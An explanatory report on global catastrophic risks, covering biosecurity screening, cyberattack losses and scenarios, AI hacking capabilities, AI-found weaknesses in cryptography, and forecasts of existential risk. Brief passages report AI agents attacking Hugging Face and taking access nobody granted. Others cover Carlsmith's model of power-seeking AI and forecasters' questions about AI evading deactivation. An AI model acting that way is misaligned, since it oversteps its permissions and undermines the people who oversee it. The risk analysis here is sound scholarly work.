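A biological design can do harm only once someone makes it, so many defences focus on that step. Scientists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check who the customer is and whether the sequence resembles a dangerous organism's. The National Academies call this an important checkpoint but want more research to make it effective. AI tools can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence no longer looks familiar, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that current screening might miss such designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. AI could also improve the screening.

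Screening also works only if nearly every supplier does it. In the first forecasting survey, the median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if suppliers were also legally required to screen orders and AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards. A 2024 US framework made screening a condition for supplying federally funded researchers, but a presidential order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework.

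Many other defences, including disease surveillance and faster vaccine development, would help in a pandemic of any origin. Governments can therefore justify funding them based on the record of natural disease, without settling how likely an engineered outbreak is.

### The five tests

Synthetic biology is a credible global catastrophic risk. The evidence for this is in one respect better than for AI or nuclear war, because contagious diseases have already killed people on a catastrophic scale. It is uncertain whether anyone could and would make a disease that did so again. The case that synthetic biology could cause human extinction rests mainly on mirror bacteria.

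| Test | Engineered pandemic | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| How bad can it get? | As bad as the worst natural pandemics, possibly worse; extinction very unlikely | Extinction of people and many other species, in theory |
| How well do people understand the mechanism? | Contagion well, the behaviour of a new design poorly | Inferred from separate molecules, with no organism to observe |
| How many actors could cause it? | Some states and skilled teams, perhaps many more with better tools | Nobody yet |
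| What evidence bears on likelihood? | Natural pandemics, one probable man-made one, past weapons programmes, forecasts of smaller epidemics | Estimates of 10 to 50 years before anyone could build one |
| Could people recover? | Probably | Perhaps not, if the bacteria spread through soil and water |

Recovery from a pandemic should be easier than from a nuclear war in one way, because disease leaves buildings, machines, farmland and libraries intact. Europe took roughly two centuries to regain its population after the Black Death, but its institutions mostly survived, and surviving labourers in several countries earned higher wages. However, most people then grew their own food, whereas a modern city depends on power, water and deliveries from workers who are hard to replace. A disease that killed a third of those workers, or only frightened them into staying at home for months, might do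 more lasting damage than its death toll would suggest.

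## Are offensive cyber capabilities a global catastrophic risk?

No cyberattack has come close to being a global catastrophe by any of the usual definitions. Unlike a pandemic, a cyberattack mostly harms machines rather than people, so by itself it is more likely to meet the economic threshold of $10 trillion than any threshold based on deaths. To kill people on a catastrophic scale, an attack would have to cut off something they need to survive, for a long time and over a large area, or help start a war.

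### What cyberattacks have cost

The reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re publish records of what natural disasters cost, but nobody keeps an equivalent for cyberattacks. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher at the University of Kent, has tried to build one from public estimates. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events between 1998 and 2024 that each cost at least 800 million dollars in 2025 prices and harmed a significant number of victims. It excludes attacks on a single company, however expensive, and includes one accidental outage.

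The 24 losses add up to about 356 billion dollars. The two largest came from SoBig in 2003 (73 billion) and MyDoom in 2004 (72.8 billion), programs that spread themselves by email. About 82 per cent of the total dates from before 2005, and no event since 2009 has reached the average of 14.8 billion. NotPetya caused the largest recent loss, 13 billion, in 2017. It started in Ukraine and spread to at least 65 countries, and the American and British governments blamed it on the Russian military.

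Natural disasters cost far more than cyber events. Using an earlier version of the database, Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, put the total cost of 21 cyber events at 310.4 billion dollars, compared with about 4.3 trillion for natural disasters between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan cost about as much as all the cyber events together.

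The data are poor, as Johansmeyer admits. Many of his figures come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which copy one another. For several of the largest events he relied on mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear to win business. The only source for the 1998 Chernobyl virus put the damage between $250 million and "several billion", so he chose $1 billion, which he calls "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". But security firms and news sites gain from alarming numbers, so the errors probably make his total too high. The true total for all those years would have to be 28 times his estimate to reach $10 trillion.

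Johansmeyer's database also leaves out everyday cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At $300 billion a year, it would pass the $10 trillion threshold in about 33 years without any single catastrophe. Cancer poses the same problem for the death threshold.

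### Why cyber damage is usually reversible

Cyberattacks can spread around the world in hours, but they cost less than storms. The WannaCry attack of 2017 reached about 150 countries and cost about 4 billion dollars, while Hurricane Ian cost about 100 billion, mostly in Florida and the Carolinas. Johansmeyer attributes the difference to reversibility, since a company can recover from an attack by wiping its computers and reloading its data from a backup, but has to rebuild after a hurricane.

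He compares two blackouts. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week because it destroyed more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers, which crews had to replace one at a time. He thinks the ease of repairing the damage from cyberattacks has so far limited how much they can cost.

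The argument explains the record well, but reversibility depends on conditions that an attacker can change. In Ukraine, engineers restored the power quickly because they could drive to the substations and work the switches by hand. The hackers had damaged some of the control equipment, and the companies were still running parts of the network manually months later. A more automated grid might not have the staff to work by hand. Similarly, a company can restore its data only if it has a clean copy. Some losses are also permanent, since nobody can take back stolen medical records or military secrets.

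### Modelled attacks and the 10-trillion-dollar threshold

*Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), a University of Cambridge study, describes a scenario in which companies lose the clean copies of their data. A fictional company makes database software that most large firms use. One of its employees hides a fault in a routine update, and the fault slowly introduces small errors into customers' data. In the standard version, nobody discovers the fault for 15 months, by which time the errors are in the backups too. Managers and investors stop trusting their own records, spending falls, and the world goes into recession.

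Insurers have commissioned or helped to produce other scenarios. In "Bashe", a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, an infected email encrypts the data on 30 million devices within 24 hours, and more than 600,000 businesses have to pay a ransom or replace their equipment (Lloyd's, *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*). The attack would cost between $85 billion and $193 billion, of which insurance would cover only $10 billion to $27 billion (Insurance Journal, 2019). Two other Lloyd's scenarios concern a blackout in the north-eastern United States and an attack on the world's financial system.

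| Event or scenario | Cost in dollars | Share of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| SoBig, the largest recorded event | 73 billion | 0.7% |
| "Bashe" ransomware, worst version | 193 billion | 1.9% |
| All 21 events in the 2024 database | 310 billion | 3.1% |
| All 24 events in the 2026 database | 356 billion | 3.6% |
| Lloyd's blackout scenario | 243 billion to more than 1 trillion | 2.4% to more than 10% |
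| Lloyd's financial scenario, over five years | 3.5 trillion | 35% |
| Cambridge database scenario, over five years | 4.5 to 15 trillion | 45% to 150% |

Only the most extreme version of the Cambridge scenario, in which nobody notices the fault for two years, passes the threshold. The rest fall slightly further short than the table shows, because the threshold dates from 2008 and prices have risen since.

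Johansmeyer thinks that the $3.5 trillion scenario "strains credulity", since it would need one event to cost more than ten times as much as every cyber catastrophe in 25 years combined. Part of the difference arises because the scenarios count all the output that the world economy loses over five years, whereas records of past events mostly count direct costs. By the broader measure, the International Monetary Fund put the cost of COVID-19 at about $13.8 trillion, far more than the epidemics of the previous 25 years would have suggested.

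A short record is also weak evidence against rare events. Ruffle and colleagues very roughly put the chance of a scenario as severe as theirs at 1 in 100 per year, though they present it as a stress test and not a prediction. If they were right, the chance of no such event in 27 years would be 0.99^27, or about 76 per cent. We would therefore expect a record without such an event whether or not the risk is that high, and the case that a cyber catastrophe could happen has to come from evidence about how it would happen.

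### Shared software and cloud providers

Many companies depend on the same few suppliers, so one failure can hit all of them at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems they needed. The World Economic Forum called it the largest IT outage in history. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

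The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost 5.4 billion dollars, while another firm, Cyence, estimated 1.7 billion. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers the lower figure, partly because insurers told him that the total was not far above their own losses. He also objects that the higher figure would make the outage costlier than WannaCry, but this argument is weak because it uses the existing record to reject evidence that might change that record. Delta Air Lines claims to have lost more than 500 million dollars, almost 30 per cent of the lower total. Either Delta lost far more than anyone else, or its claim is too high, or the total is too low. Even the higher total is only about 0.05 per cent of the threshold.

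The outage affected fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers, and a deliberate attack could reach more. Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* presents the results of a 2025 survey in which Munich Re and the modelling firm CyberCube asked 93 cybersecurity experts how bad such events could get, because there is hardly any data on them. The experts would be surprised by an attack that infected 10 per cent of the world's computers and shocked by one that infected 25 per cent, but they considered both possible, according to ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*. They expected that malware could reach 5 per cent of computers within a week, and thought that reaching that many in 12 hours would be extreme but not impossible.

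The same experts considered outages at cloud providers, the companies that run other firms' software and store their data. A handful of providers dominate the market. The experts estimated that a firm could lose about 1 per cent of its annual revenue, or nearly four days' sales, if its main provider went down for one day. Half of them expected a five-day outage to cost at least seven times as much. Losses therefore grow faster than the length of the outage, as stocks run out and customers leave.

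Even so, a five-day outage probably could not reach the threshold of 10 trillion dollars. If the affected firms lost 7 per cent of their annual revenue, their combined revenue would have to exceed 140 trillion dollars, which is more than the world produces in a year. The outage would have to last for weeks, and the experts thought anything beyond a few days was unlikely. They also thought good basic security, such as prompt updates and separate backups, could cut a firm's chance of being hit by widespread malware by 50 to 80 per cent.

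### Power, water and attackers' restraint

Past losses reflect what attackers have chosen to do, which may be much less than they could do. Criminals need their victims to stay in business and pay. Governments employ the most skilled hackers, yet Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, estimates that state attacks caused only 40 billion dollars of damage in 26 years. A government that wrecked another country's economy could expect retaliation, so it has good reason to keep its best tools for a war. In February 2024 American agencies said that hackers working for China had got into energy, water and transport networks in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied it.

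The reversibility argument does not apply to cyberattacks that break equipment, and such attacks are possible. In a 2007 test, a US government laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands to its controls. The Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Large power transformers are a particular worry because a replacement can take more than a year to arrive and few countries keep many spares.

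Hurricane Maria gives some idea of how many people a very long blackout might kill. The storm destroyed much of Puerto Rico's electricity network in September 2017, and some places had no power for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated about 2,975 extra deaths over the following months in a population of some 3.3 million, or 0.09 per cent. The same rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. That would be among the worst disasters in American history, but far short of 10 million deaths, which would be about 3 per cent of the population.

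This comparison could overstate or understate the deaths. The hurricane also destroyed roads and homes, so some of those deaths had other causes. But Puerto Rico could get fuel, food and generators from the rest of the United States, and a country without power from coast to coast would have much less help. Water pumps, sewage works, fuel stations and refrigerators all need electricity, and nobody has observed a large modern society without it for months. An attacker would also have to break equipment at many sites at once, which would take years of preparation against networks that differ from one another. This would be difficult but conceivable for a state that already had access to those networks.

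### Intrusion into nuclear command

The most serious harm hackers could do would be to cause a nuclear war, which would not require them to launch a missile. In 2018 the physicist James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the main danger is misunderstanding. Some states use the same satellites and communications for nuclear and conventional forces, so an enemy might break into them to gain an advantage in a conventional war, or only to spy. The victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, because access that lets an intruder copy messages often also lets them shut the network down. A government that found such an intruder during a crisis might strike first for fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

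The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review gave some support to this worry. It said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack, including an attack on nuclear command or warning systems. A hacker could also feed false data into a warning system. Officers may take such data seriously for a time, as they did in 1979 when a training scenario accidentally caused a false alarm.

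No hostile intrusion is publicly known to have caused a nuclear alert, though governments would probably keep such a case secret. Nuclear command systems are also harder to reach than company networks. Many are not connected to the internet, and the network that carried orders to American nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. But Stuxnet reached a plant that was not connected to the internet either, and newer equipment has more software in which attackers can look for flaws. Scholars have proposed that nuclear states promise to stay out of one another's command systems. Such a promise would be hard to verify, but it might still make a government hesitate to order an intrusion.

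### How much has AI changed?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It said that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access so that they could fix their products first. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urged governments to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that cybersecurity specialists were calmer and that some considered the wider reaction overblown.

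Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sorts out much of this disagreement by distinguishing between finding a flaw in a program and working out how to use it to take control, which is called exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

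The gain in finding flaws is less clear. After Mythos Preview appeared, the number of serious flaws reported by twenty-one organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

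The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. It got stuck on a second simulation, of an industrial plant, but Epoch AI reports that the stronger version released in April later finished that one, also in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-protected target.

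These results matter for catastrophic risk mainly because the skills are spreading. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that restricting one company's model no longer contains the danger, and he thinks a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance supports this conclusion. AI can also attack without an attacker's instructions, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

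Defenders can use the same models and have the advantage of seeing their own code, but they lose that advantage if they repair slowly. A company may take weeks to update its office computers and years to update the controllers in a factory or water plant. Epoch AI expects successful attacks to rise sharply if such models become widely available and repairs do not get faster.

### Models of AI-assisted attacks

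Murray, of the non-profit SaferAI, and colleagues tried to turn test scores into expected losses for nine kinds of attack. For each one they multiplied four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If an attack has ten steps and a hacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each, the whole attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. A small improvement at every step can therefore triple the expected losses, and a test of any single skill might not detect it.

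In seven of the nine risk models, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected loss. It did so through all four quantities, and it did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals. Most of the estimates came from an AI model that the team asked to role-play cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts also gave estimates for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, and in some cases they expected an increase more than ten times as large as the AI model did. Murray and colleagues say the results are illustrative and nobody should base decisions on the exact figures.

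The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree than for judging the risk of catastrophe. They estimate average yearly losses from fairly familiar attacks. That average could double because criminals robbed twice as many small firms, with no change in the worst possible outcome.

### AI and encryption

Digital signatures use cryptography to prove who sent a message or a piece of software. Computers normally install an update only if it carries the maker's signature. If attackers could forge signatures, they could send a harmful update to huge numbers of machines, and the owners would no longer have a safe way to receive the repair. The ability to reverse damage has kept losses from cyberattacks low, and forged signatures would remove much of that ability.

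AI began to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The US government's post-quantum standards, which should withstand future quantum computers, rely on such problems. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, an internal Claude model found a new quantum method for attacking these problems. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers calculated that, at the sizes people use, the method would need far more computing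 power than older attacks that are already impractical. It would outperform the older attacks only on much larger problems.

Two days later the US government revealed potentially more serious discoveries, separate from the published papers, which AI companies had reported privately and which affect some of the encryption in use today. In a joint statement, the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be true if the danger is real but will take time to arrive.

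Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not said which methods are affected. He understands that the experts who know have agreed to keep quiet. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised to retire older methods sooner, but gave no new dates (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). The secrecy is reasonable while systems remain exposed, but it means outsiders cannot yet judge how far to trust the official reassurance.

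One reason for calm is that engineers expect to replace encryption methods from time to time. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, stresses that a mathematical advance often does not lead to a practical way to read anyone's messages. US agencies already had orders to replace the key agreement methods in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and the signature methods by the end of 2031. Other systems have until 2035.

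The danger is that someone might use a discovery that breaks current encryption before its replacement is finished. Some devices cannot accept new encryption, so their owners will have to buy new ones. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* includes military command and control among the systems that the NSA wants to upgrade faster. Intelligence agencies can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means, and later upgrades will not protect the messages they have already collected.

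### Catastrophe or risk factor?

The answers to the five tests depend on what the attack hits.

| Test | Shared software | Power and water | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad can it get? | Trillions of dollars in the worst models, few direct deaths | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of deaths in a long national blackout | As bad as the nuclear war it starts |
| How well do people understand the mechanism? | Technical failure well, effects on the world economy poorly | Damage to equipment well, months without power poorly | Argued from military practice and past false alarms |
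| How many actors could cause it? | States, some criminals, or one supplier by accident | A few states, perhaps more with AI | A few states |
| What evidence bears on likelihood? | 24 costly events, expert surveys and stress tests | Short blackouts in Ukraine, intrusions into American networks | No publicly known case |
| Could people recover? | Yes, though slowly if backups or signatures fail | Yes, but replacing equipment could take years | As from any nuclear war |

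Cyberattacks on their own are a global catastrophic risk only under the economic threshold, and only in one extreme scenario. Under the thresholds based on deaths, they qualify mostly because they could lead to nuclear war. Nobody has described a credible way for a cyberattack to cause human extinction, or a permanent collapse in Ord's wider sense, without first leading to a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI. Cyberattacks are therefore better described as a risk factor. This term also draws attention to what else is happening at the time of an attack, which may matter more than the attack's own cost.

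In May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a criminal gang encrypted much of the Irish national health service's computer system. Hospitals cancelled appointments, and staff went back to pen and paper. The gang handed over the decryption key within a week without receiving a ransom, but the service still needed about four months to restore all its servers. In a more severe pandemic, fewer technicians would have been available to do this work, and the delay would have affected more patients.

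## Can the likelihood of these catastrophes be estimated and compared?

Researchers have estimated the likelihood of most of these catastrophes, but only the asteroid estimates are based mainly on counts of past events. The rest depend heavily on judgement, and for AI and engineered pandemics the highest published estimates are thousands of times the lowest. Comparisons are most reliable within a single study, where people answered the same kind of question about each danger.

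### Where the estimates come from

Past impacts are a good guide to the risk from asteroids. Craters show how often large ones have hit the Earth. One as big as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits roughly every 100 million years, which is about a one-in-a-million chance per century. The present risk is lower, because astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none found so far is on course to hit us in the next hundred years.

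There is little historical record from which to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters disagreed about whether the base rate was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were not global catastrophes, or one or two events in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", under which the yearly rate of something that hasn't happened in n years is probably below 3/n. For 77 years, that gives an upper limit of about 4 per cent a year, which is almost no help because a rate that high would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly certain. Others counted near misses, but then had to guess how likely each was to have ended in war.

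Causal models split the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI in 2021, and Hadshar lists his first four steps, all by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive (40 per cent).
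4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth (65 per cent).

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, which gives about 14 per cent before the last two. Those two, that people permanently lose power and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe, bring the estimate down to 5 per cent. He later raised it to more than 10 per cent. Setting out the steps lets a critic say which one is wrong, but every input is still Carlsmith's own opinion. Estimates from models that use more data can be unstable too. In GovAI's full report on lone bioterrorists, AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1 per cent, but in GovAI's summary of the same work the figure is 0.6 per cent.

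Survey estimates depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the usual one for a global catastrophe.

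| Danger | Frequency record | Causal models | Surveys and tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Good | Good for the impact, weaker for its effects on society | Rarely needed |
| Nuclear war | One war and disputed near misses | Good for blast, poor for how a war would start | Yes |
| AI | Control failures, no catastrophe | Chains of judgements like Carlsmith's | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | Small attacks and one probable accident | Several, with very different results | Yes |
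| Cyber | Costly events, none catastrophic | Insurers' scenarios | Mostly on crime losses and the spread of malware |

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known attempt to compare these dangers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on a particular danger and some on existential risk in general. From June to October they forecast individually, then joined teams, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

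The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for distant questions they paid people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best also gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for all superforecasters. Better forecasters may see less risk, but superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

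The table gives the median chances by 2100, in per cent, alongside Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. The pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, because the organisers kept those questions out of the main tournament for fear that the discussion would spread dangerous ideas. The experts in each row are specialists in that danger, except in the last row, which covers experts of every kind.

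| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13 | 12 | 0.38 | 3 | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 4 | 8 | 0.074 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 | 0.85 | 0.0018 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.05 | – | 0.0043 | – | 0.01 |
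| Any cause | 9 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 16.7 |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the others, because they run twenty years longer and include permanent collapse and dystopia. They are also one person's judgement. He reached 10 per cent for AI by assuming about an even chance that machines would surpass human intelligence within a century and, if they did, a one in five chance of existential catastrophe. He warned that any of his numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

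The table gives little support to Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, if not on their size. Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters put the extinction risk from AI at only about five times that from nuclear war. Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens at 33 times that from nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters put the extinction risk from nuclear war at seven times that from engineered pathogens. All three sources rank AI first for extinction and natural causes far behind. For catastrophes short of extinction, however, the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear war at nearly twice that from AI.

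Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from the named causes add up to less than 0.5 per cent, but they gave 1 per cent for any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and some forecasters may have allowed for causes not on the list. More strangely, the biology specialists' median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two answers, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing the pathogen. Only seven of the specialists answered the final survey on pathogens, so one or two people could have moved the median.

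### Why discussion did not close the gap

Participants in the study described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argued for four months and were offered money for persuading others, but hardly any of them changed their minds. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will ever check the answer. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

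The choice of participants probably mattered too. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that takes existential risk very seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten most of the subject by the time it came.

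The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller group and more time. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a study of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the question and seem to have understood each other well, but barely changed their estimates. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

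In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described what the two groups agreed on. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing.

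The sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They gave this event about a 1 per cent chance of happening by 2030. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acquired access that nobody had given them, but some of them waited when the company revoked it, so the event has not clearly happened.

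### What has happened to the forecasts since

By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average chance of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

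That favours the experts on AI, but across all the questions the two groups did about equally well, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters typically did worse than a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. Most importantly for existential risk, people's accuracy on these questions had no relation to how much long-term risk they saw, so being right about 2025 doesn't yet show whom to trust about 2100. Finding out will require more results, and perhaps a very long wait.

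The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that over nine months superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by more than the experts had, and the two groups' forecasts had become almost identical. AI is still progressing faster than both groups expect. That spring they forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, succeeding 80% of the time. A model passed three hours in May, before the survey had closed.

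The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a later survey of the panel, which made the disagreement about timing explicit by asking for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The table gives the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period.

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
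|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: as good as the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional forecasts are more useful than a single number because governments can track which of the two scenarios is occurring. The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage in one event by 2050, and most expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

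### A worked case: extinction from engineered pathogens

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the same risk in three ways, and the highest estimate is more than 12,000 times the lowest.

Participants surveyed at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use this as their upper figure. Their lower figure, 0.05 per cent, is the same group's answer for natural pandemics, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from engineered ones.

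**Laboratory research.** Here they started from a 2015 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific of research on viruses that could cause pandemics:

1. Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent.
2. It judged deliberate misuse about as serious, so they doubled the figure.
3. They assumed that a quarter of such research happens in the United States, and multiplied by four. This gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year worldwide.
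4. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse.

The result is between 1.6 and 80 chances in 100 million a year. The last step matters most, and they call it "somewhat arbitrary".

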